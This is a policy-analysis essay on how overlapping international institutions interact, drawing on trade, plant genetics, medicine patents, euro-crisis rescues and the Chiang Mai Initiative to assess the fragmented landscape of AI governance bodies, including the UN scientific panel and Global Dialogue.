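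Developing countries responded at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where they had the votes. In 1983 they got it to adopt a non-binding declaration that all plant genetic resources, including those improved by breeders, were the common heritage of mankind. Eight industrialized countries entered reservations. In 1989 the FAO added an annex that eased the dispute without settling it. A second annex, in 1991, nearly reversed the 1983 declaration by affirming that states had sovereign rights over their plant genes. Biotechnology had made wild plants look valuable, and developing countries now wanted to own them. They went on to seek payment through the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which requires users of genetic resources to share the benefits with the countries that supply them.

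American drug, entertainment and technology companies wanted stronger intellectual property rules abroad, so the United States pursued them in the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in return. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, obliges WTO members to grant patents on microorganisms and to protect plant varieties, either with patents or with a special system. The WTO could enforce these rules. By contrast, Raustiala and Victor judge that the FAO and the biodiversity convention had very little effect on how genetic resources moved.

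The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same member states, but a government could easily contradict itself because different ministries handled different negotiations. Environment ministries ran the biodiversity talks, trade ministries negotiated TRIPS, and agriculture ministries dominated the FAO. Some contradictions were deliberate. Raustiala and Victor use the term "strategic inconsistency" for a rule that states write in one forum to force a change in another, and they count the biodiversity convention's language on patents as an example.

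The conflict caused practical problems for the international gene banks, which had always shared their seeds freely. At first they tried ignoring the new ownership claims, or separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones. That was expensive and nearly unworkable, because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains from different countries. After about a decade, governments agreed on a new FAO treaty that created a common pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that commercialize products from the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

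The institutions in the plant genes complex eventually divided their work on staple crops, but inconsistencies lasted elsewhere. TRIPS negotiators had planned to review their vague rule on plant varieties in 1998, but the review had barely started by the end of 2003. Raustiala and Victor suggest that the type of forum matters, because a specialized body can wait until its members agree, as the FAO did over the gene banks, while a broad negotiation with a public deadline has to produce a text even if they don't.

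### Who gains from a choice of forums

In a commentary for The Governance Post, the political scientist Benjamin Faude lists four choices that let states shop among forums: where to table a proposal, which of two conflicting rules to implement, where to bring a dispute, and which organization to use for an operation. Shopping for a place to make a proposal may do little harm beyond duplicating meetings. Shopping among rules does more damage, since states that each implement only the least burdensome rule will provide too little of what the rules were meant to provide. Forum shopping also harms the organizations, which depend on states for resources and so have reason to fight over jurisdiction and to supply what their members demand.

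Scholars disagree about who benefits when institutions overlap. *Let's Justify! How Regime Complexes Enhance the Normative Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Faude and Große-Kreul, 2020) summarizes the debate. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue that fragmentation produces an order that serves powerful states and can be changed only by them, while Jonathan Kuyper argues that overlapping institutions empower weaker actors. The history of rules on plant genes gives some support to both views. Developing countries used the FAO and the biodiversity convention to raise claims that trade ministers would probably have ignored, but the United States got its rules into the one agreement with a strong means of enforcement. That seems the more valuable gain if the aim is to change what companies and governments do.

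The effect may also depend on how much the institutions differ. In *Race to the Bottom?*, Pratt (2018) argues that when institutions can substitute for one another, forum shopping generally weakens their ability to get states to change their policies. States have fewer alternatives to choose from when institutions do different things. This is a bad sign for AI governance, where the many institutions differ only weakly in function.

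### How a division of labor can emerge without a designer

Faude and another political scientist, Thomas Gehring, have a more hopeful theory. They accept that states exploit overlap for their own ends, but argue that the same states also have a reason to repair the damage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two institutions regulate the same subject, and many states belong to both.
2. These states disagree about which institution's rules should prevail, and each pushes for the one it prefers.
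3. But they also want both institutions to keep working. If the rules contradict each other, a state that belongs to both cannot keep all its promises, and it loses some of the benefits of each institution.
4. Each state therefore considers the effect on the second institution when it negotiates in the first.
5. The institutions adapt. One may specialize in a task that it does better than the other, or each may write the other's main objective into its own rules.
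6. As these adjustments accumulate, the overlap shrinks, and so does the opportunity for forum shopping. A division of labor emerges, although no state set out to create it.

A made-up example shows what the theory depends on. Suppose exporting countries want a trade body's rules to govern a product, and importing countries prefer an environmental body's rules. The numbers show how much each group values each outcome.

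| Outcome | Exporters | Importers |
|---|---|---|
| The trade body's rules prevail | 4 | 1 |
| The environmental body's rules prevail | 1 | 4 |
| The two bodies divide the subject | 3 | 3 |
| The rules clash | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers any settlement to a clash, and dividing the subject is an obvious compromise. But if the exporters would lose little from a clash, perhaps because they never joined the environmental body, and value it at 3.5, they will reject the compromise and hold out for the trade body's rules. The importers still get nothing from a clash, so they do better to give in and take 1. If the importers also gain from a clash and value it at 2, no settlement is possible, because the only one the exporters prefer to a clash gives the importers 1.

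The theory's two conditions correspond to these variations. The first is that enough important states belong to both institutions and need both. The second is that power is reasonably balanced between the supporters of each institution. Gehring and Faude expect balanced power to produce the more sophisticated arrangements, in which two institutions govern a subject together over a long period instead of merely dividing subjects between them. They support the theory with two cases in which states had sharply opposed interests.

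### Genetically modified crops

Before 1994, world trade rules left countries fairly free to keep out genetically modified crops, provided they treated domestic and foreign crops alike. One of the agreements that came with the WTO now requires countries that restrict imports on health grounds to have scientific evidence and a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may still restrict imports as a precaution, but it has to seek more information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

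In 1995 the parties to the biodiversity convention began negotiating the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which deals with the same trade from the importing countries' side. Oberthür and Gehring (2006), in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, found that each institution limited the other. The biosafety talks first kept the WTO from taking up biotechnology. Canada, Japan and the United States proposed in 1999 that it do so, but developing countries in particular objected, pointing to the talks already under way, and the proposals failed.

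Then the WTO shaped the protocol. A group of exporting countries argued that the protocol's rules had to be compatible with trade law. They would have opposed restrictions anyway, but the argument persuaded the European Union and many developing countries, which wanted strong biosafety rules without breaking their WTO commitments. The protocol therefore requires risk assessments to be scientific, much as the WTO agreement does. An exporter needs the importing country's informed consent before shipping modified seeds, but crops for food, animal feed or processing, which make up about 90% of the trade, are generally exempt from that procedure.

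The importing countries won some points too. Under the protocol, a country may act without scientific certainty, and it has no explicit duty to treat its precautions as provisional or to review them. It may also consider social and economic effects if this is consistent with its other international obligations. Oberthür and Gehring conclude that governments can interpret the two sets of rules consistently, though nothing guarantees that they will. They were surprised at how well the supposedly weak biosafety regime had fared against the WTO.

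This is fairly good evidence for the theory, because states in both institutions changed their positions to avoid a clash. But the division of labor held only among states that had accepted both the trade rules and the biodiversity rules. The United States had never joined the biodiversity convention, and had less to lose. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. The WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2006, and held that the panel did not have to consider the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

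### Patents on medicines

TRIPS also required WTO members to protect patents on medicines, which raised prices and reduced access in poorer countries. Faude and Große-Kreul describe how developing countries and health campaigners responded by getting the World Health Organization (WHO) to monitor how the agreement affected public health. The WHO's findings put pressure on the WTO to justify its rules.

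In November 2001 the WTO's members unanimously adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirms that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health." Meanwhile, the World Intellectual Property Organization concentrated on helping developing countries write laws that complied with TRIPS. In Faude's account, the result was a three-way division of labor in which the WHO produced the knowledge, the WTO adapted its rules, and the World Intellectual Property Organization helped countries apply them.

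The declaration sets out how governments should read TRIPS but leaves patents in place, so Faude's claim that health concerns now trump patent rights is too strong. The practical results have been uneven. A country without a drug industry gained little from the right to override a patent, so in 2003 the WTO's members agreed to let such countries import generic versions. The procedure was cumbersome, and over the next two decades only Rwanda imported a drug under it. The division of work among the three organizations also did not stop a powerful state from bypassing them all, as the United States did by writing stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements.

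### Limits of the evidence

The theory succeeded in two hard tests, where interests conflicted sharply, and this counts in its favor. But two successes cannot show how often a division of labor emerges, or how often states leave a contradiction alone because it suits them. Both cases also involve the WTO, whose members value access to one another's markets and can take one another to its tribunals, so they have unusually strong reasons to avoid contradicting its rules. States might tolerate the same contradiction between two weak organizations.

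In the plant genes case, environment and trade ministries from the same government wrote conflicting rules for years. This is a further difficulty for the theory, which treats a state as a single actor that weighs its interests in two institutions. Shared membership helps only if somebody in each government compares its commitments in both, and that may require the head of government to take an interest.

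Treaties can also conflict without their rules contradicting each other. Oberthür and Gehring give the example of one treaty that protects cod and another that protects herring. Cod eat herring, so the success of the first treaty harms the second, even if fishermen comply with both. The growth of HFCs under the Montreal Protocol was a similar problem. States that only try to keep their promises consistent would not notice such conflicts, so somebody has to monitor the treaties' effects.

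A larger sample suggests that states' motives affect whether they cooperate. In *The complex effects of regime complexity*, Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025) examined 77 conflicts over which institution's rules should prevail. They argue that when two institutions happen to respond to a new event in incompatible ways, the states involved usually have no wish to undermine either institution and are likely to cooperate. When a state deliberately creates the conflict to gain an advantage, cooperation is less likely and the institutions tend to drift further apart. Their cluster analysis found a benign group of conflicts, a malign group and a mixed one. Gehring and Faude's mechanism should work best in the benign group. It offers much less reassurance when a state sets up a rival institution to weaken an existing one.

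### When environmental negotiators defer to trade law

Trade law can affect an environmental treaty even if no dispute reaches the WTO. Negotiators may leave out trade restrictions because they expect a challenge, an influence critics call a chilling effect.

The Montreal Protocol bans trade with countries outside the treaty in the chemicals it controls, unless those countries follow its rules anyway. Many lawyers thought the ban was open to challenge, because world trade law generally requires member countries of the trade system to treat their trading partners equally. The protocol's negotiators knew of this danger and drafted the ban narrowly.

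Climate negotiators did not go as far. Zelli (2011), in *Regime Conflicts and Their Management in Global Environmental Governance*, compared what the climate regime and the WTO had produced where they overlapped, and concluded that the WTO had prevailed. The Kyoto Protocol allowed for policies that might restrict trade, such as taxes on energy-intensive imports, but the climate regime's provisions on them remained vague and non-binding. Its parties adopted no restrictions on trade in carbon-intensive goods, or even agreed on what good practice would be. Several voluntary climate partnerships of the early 2000s also avoided restricting trade. The only significant international forum for discussing the conflict as a whole was a WTO committee.

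The absence of a rule is weak evidence of what prevented it. Many governments did not want climate-related trade restrictions and might have refused them even without the WTO. Ideas may also have played a part. *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads* links this conflict and the one over modified crops to the dominance of liberal environmentalism, broadly the belief that environmental protection and open markets should support each other. It describes regime complexes as places where states both spread and contest that belief. The EU has since introduced a carbon charge on some imports, which suggests that WTO law hindered a large economy acting alone less than it hindered a treaty that needed broad agreement.

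Whatever the cause, one institution stayed out of the other's area. This kept their rules legally consistent, but it also left undone a task that might have helped to reduce emissions. A division of labor can therefore leave a gap without any visible conflict.

### How the WTO lost its appeals body

The WTO also shows what happens when an established institution stops performing a function, in this case hearing appeals. When two members have a dispute, a panel rules on it first, and for many years the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. Three of the seven heard each case. Each appointment required a consensus of all WTO members, so any one of them could block it.

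The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body for several years. It complained that the body exceeded its powers, treated its own rulings as precedents and missed its deadlines. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members expired, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since, although WTO rules still require it to.

The loss of appeals, the fourth or fifth step in a long procedure, also weakened the panels, because a panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending. A losing state can now block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to the empty tribunal, which leaves the winning side without a binding decision. Indonesia did this in 2022 after a panel ruled for the EU and against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it in 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminum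 tariffs.

In 2020 some members, including the EU, China, Canada and Brazil, set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an existing WTO rule that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration. Its members promise in advance to take their appeals against one another to arbitrators from a standing pool, and to accept the result. After Britain joined in June 2025, the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately.

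By the end of July 2025, MPIA arbitrators had decided two appeals, one over Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe and the other over Chinese court orders that restrained patent holders from suing in other countries. The arrangement has more effect than this count suggests, because a state that cannot block a ruling by appealing has more reason to settle or comply. But unless both sides agree to arbitrate, the MPIA does not cover disputes involving states outside it, such as the United States, India and Indonesia. The disputes over nickel and steel are among those excluded.

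Gehring and Faude's theory fits this outcome quite well. The states that most needed binding appeals repaired the system among themselves, and the EU and China cooperated on it despite serious trade disputes with each other. The United States saw less to lose and did not take part. The voluntary substitute restored binding appeals for the states that wanted them, but it could not bind the United States, whose refusal had caused the problem.

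AI governance meets the theory's conditions in only a few places. The United States and China both belong to the UN, but so far neither relies on its AI bodies for anything important. The G7 and the OECD include the United States but not China, and the United States is not in the new China-led AI organization. Technical standards come closest to meeting the conditions. Both countries take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, and both have companies that would lose sales if standards diverged. Both also belong to the WTO and have a great deal at stake in the chip trade, but each can invoke national security there, and the losing side can still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. This suggests that American-backed and Chinese-backed institutions could plausibly come to divide the work on testing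 methods and product standards. They are much less likely to do so on limits for the most capable models, where each side may think it gains more from staying free of the other's rules than it loses from having conflicting ones.

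## How overlapping lenders handled financial emergencies

Financial rescues are a better test of whether overlapping institutions can respond to an emergency than the climate and trade cases, which offer little evidence because negotiators can take years. A government that can no longer borrow from investors may run out of money on a known date, and its rescuers have to agree on an amount and conditions before then.

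The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the main lender to governments in financial emergencies, and usually asks them to cut deficits or reform their economies in return. Since the 1970s, groups of countries have also set up regional emergency funds. *International regime complexity in sovereign crisis finance* (Henning, 2023) counts eleven by 2020. Between 2014 and 2019, the IMF took part in 15 rescue packages above $5 billion, and nearly all of them included substantial money from other lenders.

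### The first Greek package

Several institutions monitored the euro area's economies before its debt crisis, but they tended to make the same mistakes. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) that the Fund shared the common belief that a sudden loss of financing could not happen inside the euro area. Like most other experts, IMF staff missed the growing risks in some countries' banks.

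In late 2009 and early 2010, European governments debated what to do about Greece and kept the IMF on the sidelines. Once they had settled on a joint rescue, they moved faster:

- 25 March 2010: euro-area leaders declare that they are ready to lend alongside the IMF.
- 11 April: their finance ministers set out the terms, and preparations for a joint program begin the next day.
- 23 April: Greece formally asks for help.
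- 2 May: Greece and its lenders agree on a program.
- 9 May: the IMF's board approves its share, and €5.5 billion arrives the following week.
- 18 May: Greece receives €14.5 billion from European governments.

The European money arrived 25 days after the request and only one day before a large debt repayment. Reuters' *EU, IMF agree 110 billion euros bailout for Greece* (2010) reported that ministers had timed the first bailout payment to meet it.

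The package totaled €110 billion over three years, with euro-area governments promising €80 billion and the IMF €30 billion. The governments lent individually, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, pooled the loans. Under the lenders' agreement, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, the Commission led the talks with Greece but needed every lender's approval to sign the loan contract. The European Central Bank (ECB) advised on the program but did not lend to the Greek government, because its rules forbid it to finance governments. The Commission, the ECB and the IMF became known as the troika.

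They repeated the arrangement in later rescues. The table gives the amounts that lenders committed, in billions of euros.

| Program | IMF | European lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2010 | 30 | 80 |
| Ireland, 2010 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Portugal, 2011 | 26 | 52 |
| Greece, 2012 | 28 | 144.7 |
| Cyprus, 2013 | 1 | 9 |

Troika staff visited each country to check whether it was keeping its promises, and further payments depended on these reviews. In September 2010, for example, the IMF (2010) completed its first review of Greece and released another €2.57 billion. More lenders also meant more conditions. The IMF's program for Greece contained an average of 22.5 structural measures a year, compared with an average of 8.5 across all the programs it approved in 2010, and the EU's list of measures was much longer. National officials regarded the two lists as one program and struggled to carry it out.

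### The dispute over Greek debt

The lenders disagreed most seriously about whether Greece should first reduce what it owed to private investors. Under a 2002 policy, the IMF could make exceptionally large loans only to countries whose debt was sustainable with a high probability. The Greek loan was 32 times the country's quota (its financial stake in the Fund), far above the normal limit of six times. IMF staff could not say that Greece's debt met the test.

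The Commission, the ECB and some euro-area governments firmly opposed reducing Greece's debt. By late March 2010, when they invited the IMF in, they had already ruled it out. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than two years earlier, and many policymakers feared another panic. Senior IMF officials were divided. Some thought Greece could recover without debt relief, while others thought relief was necessary and manageable. Still others agreed that the debt was probably unsustainable but considered a reduction too risky or impossible in the time left. The IMF's board approved the loan and added an exception to its policy for crises that threatened to spread internationally, without the careful review that such a change would normally receive.

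Greece's private creditors accepted losses two years later, in the spring of 2012, when they exchanged bonds with a face value of €199 billion for new ones. This gave Greece relief worth about €100 billion, or more than half its annual output. By then many investors had reduced their holdings, so there was less private debt left to cut. IMF staff concluded in 2013 that an early reduction would have been better for Greece, though its European partners would not have accepted one. To Vima (2016) reported that Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, answered the evaluators' criticism by calling Greece "unique."

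The debt test was meant to prevent lending to a country that could not repay. The IMF had the duty and the expertise to apply it, but it joined a rescue whose main terms others had already decided. An institution may weaken or abandon a strict rule when it works with partners who don't share it.

### Why creditor states wanted several institutions

Europe had the money and staff to manage without the IMF, and it had carried out four smaller rescues on its own in the 1980s and 1990s. Almost all European policymakers at first wanted to act alone again, but the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, insisted on including the IMF. Since the lenders had to decide unanimously, she could make the IMF's involvement a condition of German support.

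Henning explains her choice as a way of controlling the Commission. Germany distrusted it as a negotiator, partly because it oversaw both the debtor and the creditor countries. Political scientists call an institution's movement away from what its member states want "agency drift." In *Tangled Governance* (2017), his book on the crisis, and in later work, Henning argues that creditor states use overlapping institutions to limit such drift:

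1. The states add a second institution to check one that they do not trust.
2. They give neither authority over the other, because an institution at the top might also drift.
3. When the institutions reach a deadlock, the leading creditor states, which have influence in several of them, settle it and tilt the result toward their own preferences.
4. These states therefore have little reason to write rules in advance for resolving disputes, since such rules would make their mediation less necessary.

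In the euro crisis, sometimes the G7 finance ministers mediated between the lenders, and sometimes Merkel did. Henning (2019), in *Regional Arrangements and the IMF at 75*, adds that the convention of appointing a European to head the IMF made informal coordination much easier. He accepts that disputes between the institutions could be expensive, but thinks the creditor states put control first.

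Susanne Lütz, another political scientist, emphasizes money. According to a summary of her work in Research Features, cooperating with the IMF let European creditors spread the cost of lending more widely. Both motives may have mattered, but Henning's explains more, because European governments wanted the IMF to monitor the 2012 rescue of Spain's banks and the third Greek program in 2015 even though it put no money into either. But German control was far from complete. The IMF was more lenient toward Ireland and Greece than the Commission and the ECB were, which surprised the German government.

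### The Chiang Mai Initiative

East Asian creditors also used the IMF to control regional lending, with a very different result. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, which left many governments in the region hostile to the IMF, they built a network of currency swaps, in which one central bank lends dollars against another country's currency. Thirteen countries and Hong Kong combined these swaps into the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization in 2010 and doubled its size to $240 billion in 2014. China, Japan and South Korea provide 80% of the total, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*.

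A member can borrow up to 40% of its allotment without an IMF program. Indonesia, for example, can borrow about $9.1 billion of its $22.8 billion this way. The share was 20% until 2014 and 30% until 2020, according to *Empowering Financial Security* (2025) by AMRO, the initiative's research office in Singapore, which monitors members' economies. Southeast Asian governments wanted to weaken the link to the IMF, but Japan and China long resisted because they doubted the region could design and enforce a rescue program by itself.

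No member has ever drawn on the initiative, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. AMRO (2026) attributes this partly to the region's resilience and the availability of other money. Henning mainly blames the IMF link. He thinks some countries, such as Indonesia, would very probably have asked for help without such a link, either in 2008–2009, when the earlier swap network had a similar one, or during the market turmoil of 2014. The pandemic is weaker evidence for his view, because no euro-area country used the special credit line that Europe's own fund offered in 2020 either.

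Governments relied on their own savings instead. By October 2020, Southeast Asian countries held more than $1 trillion in foreign currency reserves, well over a third of their combined annual output. This insurance is expensive because they could have invested some of the money at home for a higher return. Some Asian countries also turned to foreign central banks, as South Korea did when it borrowed dollars from the US Federal Reserve in 2008.

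A regional fund without a formal IMF link can lend too readily. The Latin American Reserve Fund needs only six of its eight governors to approve a loan, and it has lent often. But it has only about $4 billion in capital, and one of its borrowers, Venezuela, effectively defaulted. Henning believes the IMF would have refused the loan to Venezuela.

### Hierarchy and differentiation

*Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt 2021) offers a general explanation of why some regime complexes work better than others. Unlike most scholars, Henning and Pratt include complexes in which one institution has authority over the rest. They define hierarchy as the extent to which institutions accept another's right to make final rules or decisions, and differentiation as the extent to which institutions perform different functions. Hierarchy reduces conflicts between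 rules and differentiation limits forum shopping, so both should lead states to change their policies more.

| Type of complex | Expected change in states' policies | What dissatisfied states do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, differentiated | Strong | Little, since change is hard | Financial regulation |
| Hierarchical, undifferentiated | Intermediate | Shift work to another existing body | Peacekeeping |
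| Nonhierarchical, differentiated | Intermediate | Create new bodies | Climate |
| Nonhierarchical, undifferentiated | Weak | Both | Biodiversity, including plant genes |

Henning and Pratt expect conflicting rules and frequent forum shopping in a complex whose institutions have little hierarchy and little specialization. They also expect such a complex to be unstable. Unless states manage the disputes themselves or block a settlement, competition should eventually push the institutions into a hierarchy or into separate niches, much as trade and environmental bodies spontaneously divided their work.

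The troika was low on both dimensions, but it imposed harsh policies on its borrowers. The five euro-area countries with programs improved their budget balances by an average of 5.1% of annual output, after adjusting for the state of the economy. Henning explains this with a third factor, collaboration. Creditor states made the institutions offer a single package, so no borrower could play one lender off against another. This is plausible, but he added the factor to explain a case that did not fit, so that case cannot also test his explanation.

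Judging by the survey of its institutions, AI governance also appears to be low on both dimensions. If Henning is right, it could still work, but only if a group of states with influence in several of these institutions made them cooperate.

### What made a fast response possible

The euro-area lenders acted quickly once a dominant group of states had agreed. Germany and its partners controlled most of the money and had considerable influence in the IMF, so they could overcome a deadlock between institutions. Their dominance was less helpful before they agreed, because any lender could block the European loans. That veto probably contributed to the months of delay before Greece's request.

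Having money ready in advance also helped. The IMF had funds and a fast-track procedure for emergencies, so it could pay within days of its board's decision. Europe had no common fund for euro-area governments. The Eurogroup (2010), the committee of euro-area finance ministers, noted that some national parliaments still had to approve the first payment. On the day the IMF approved the Greek loan, EU ministers agreed to create two temporary funds with a combined €500 billion. A permanent fund of the same size replaced them in 2012. By contrast, Chiang Mai members keep their contributions in their own reserves until a member borrows, although they are discussing a move to paid-in capital.

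Having funds already in place did not guarantee a faster rescue. Portugal, which could use the new European funds, waited 42 days between its request and the IMF's approval, while Greece waited 16. The Greek figure understates how long that rescue took, because the lenders had started preparing before the formal request, but this also suggests that early preparation can save more time than a standing fund.

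Greece's lenders had only partly agreed on a lead body. The Commission negotiated for all the European lenders, which spared Greece fifteen separate negotiations, but neither it nor the IMF could overrule the other. The IMF has since described two ways of working with regional funds. Under a "lead agency" model, the regional fund defers to the IMF's analysis and conditions. Under "coherent program design," which the IMF expects to use with Europe, neither institution defers, so they start talking early. A lead body must also be acceptable to the countries that need help. The IMF has a clear leading role in the Chiang Mai Initiative, and that role seems to have kept borrowers away.

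A lead body is more useful for setting loan conditions than for analysing an economy. Henning argues that competition between lenders over conditions is harmful because borrowers look for the easiest terms and lose time. Pakistan reportedly approached Saudi Arabia, China and the United Arab Emirates before it turned to the IMF in October 2018. But rival analyses of an economy can improve one another. The same distinction may apply to AI incidents, where several bodies could usefully investigate the cause but should not issue conflicting instructions for containment. Some of those incidents would also leave far less time to respond than the 25 days between Greece's request for help and the first European payment.

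### Were the rescues too slow and costly?

The Independent Evaluation Office found the troika efficient in most of its talks with national governments, but concluded that the IMF had "lost its characteristic agility as a crisis manager." Greece's first program went off track in 2011, and a second one replaced it in March 2012. By 2013, Greek output was 77% of its 2009 level, and unemployment had risen from 9.6% to 27.5%.

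Some European officials told the evaluators that the programs had succeeded, even in Greece, because they prevented the euro area from breaking up. Ireland finished its program on schedule and repaid most of its IMF loans early, and Portugal also regained access to the bond markets. Reducing Greece's debt in May 2010 might have started a wider panic, when Europe had no funds in place to protect other countries. Nobody can test this, and IMF officials disagreed about it at the time.

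It is also unclear how much of the damage came from having several lenders. A purely European rescue probably wouldn't have reduced Greece's debts either, since the Commission, the ECB and leading governments all opposed doing so. If that was a mistake, it happened mainly because of what the dominant creditors wanted. Their power to settle disputes also made it easier for them to override a warning.

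The joint loans did not end the crisis. After Portugal's rescue, the yield on its ten-year bonds kept rising, from 10.9% in June 2011 to 13.9% the following January. Ireland's borrowing costs began to fall early in 2012, but Portugal and Greece had to wait until late 2012 and early 2013. Several experts whom the evaluators consulted thought the turning point was a series of European decisions in the summer of 2012. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the bank then announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of government bonds from countries in a European rescue program, though it has never bought any under that scheme. On this view, the overlapping lenders gained time, and the panic eased largely because one institution had the means to act on a scale that investors found credible.

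## The UN scientific panel and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The euro-area lenders overlapped, but a few creditor states had enough influence in all of them to make them act together. AI governance has many more institutions, and no group of states has that kind of influence over them. Since 2025 the UN has added a scientific panel and an annual conference, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any state can join.

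### Many institutions with similar functions

Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, and two colleagues carried out the survey that found AI institutions to be nonhierarchical, concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* tracks AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. It describes regime complexes by their scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, or roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they overlap, and whether some have authority over others. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) links the rapid growth in the number of AI institutions to AI's effects across borders, which led governments and private bodies to look for global answers.

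Restraint in a race, crisis response and developer oversight involve thirteen tasks in total. If a hundred institutions each picked one of those tasks at random, the chance that none would pick a particular task would be (12/13)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. So if a task goes undone, a shortage of institutions is probably not the reason. The institutions have clustered around the same activities, presumably those that require the least of governments.

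Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI was on the agenda of a G7 summit in France, three UN gatherings in Geneva, and two sets of meetings in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, which the OECD already had a scheme for classifying. At one of the Geneva meetings, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held a workshop on testing AI models, and a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative to pool testing resources. Having more than one group work on good tests may be useful, but Tanner and colleagues describe no decision at any of these meetings that requires anyone to receive urgent incident reports.

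A count of institutions is limited evidence because it gives a minor committee the same weight as the European Union. Broad categories may also make bodies that do different work look alike.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel publishes one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs as needed.

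The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus. The United States objected to the selection, calling it nontransparent. Its representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The list nevertheless included two nominees from the United States and one from Russia, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

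The resolution limits the panel in several ways:

- It synthesizes and analyzes existing research, so its job does not include testing models.
- Its reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," which rules out telling governments what to do.
- It may not deal with military AI.
- It has no right to demand information from companies or governments.
- Its staff support has to come from the UN's existing resources, with voluntary donations on top.

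The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report in July 2026 and called it preliminary. As Tanner and colleagues summarize the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

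The report argues that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. This is a problem for a panel that reports once a year. At the growth rate the panel found, the length of the tasks that agents can handle increases between three and eight times between reports. The United Nations describes the panel as an "early-warning system," which is reasonable for slow trends such as the concentration of computing power, but the panel would be of little use in a sudden event such as an agent's escape. The co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution includes no emergency procedure.

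The resolution also does not require governments to approve the panel's findings, whereas the IPCC's members approve its findings line by line. This should make the panel faster, but it leaves governments freer to dispute the findings.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of up to two days a year for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the event drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

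The Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and exchange experience. It cannot adopt binding rules, and it too must leave out military AI. Its first product was an 18-page summary that the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released in September. The second meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a slightly stronger task, because its co-chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the broad participation built into the Dialogue's design gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

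The organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack AI skills, computers and services. Most other groups put safety first. A forum that gives 193 governments an equal say will therefore probably spend much of its time on access to AI, which is a legitimate aim but does little to restrain an AI race.

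Neither UN body is likely to gain new powers soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker in September 2026 that AI executives' calls to slow development were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. The resolution leaves the future of the panel and the Dialogue to a review during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Member states could propose a separate resolution before then, but it would not have much effect on the leading developers without American support.

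In July 2026, a participant at a Brookings Institution discussion said the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without writing new rules. But an orchestrator needs something to offer its partners, and a two-day conference with no budget of its own can offer mainly publicity and contacts.

### Two scientific assessments

Governments already had an expert assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report, before the UN panel was created. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned it, and about a hundred experts write it with Bengio as chair. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. Like the panel, the report's writers review published research and make no policy recommendations. They cover the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, whereas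 the panel also covers matters such as the economy, human rights and culture.

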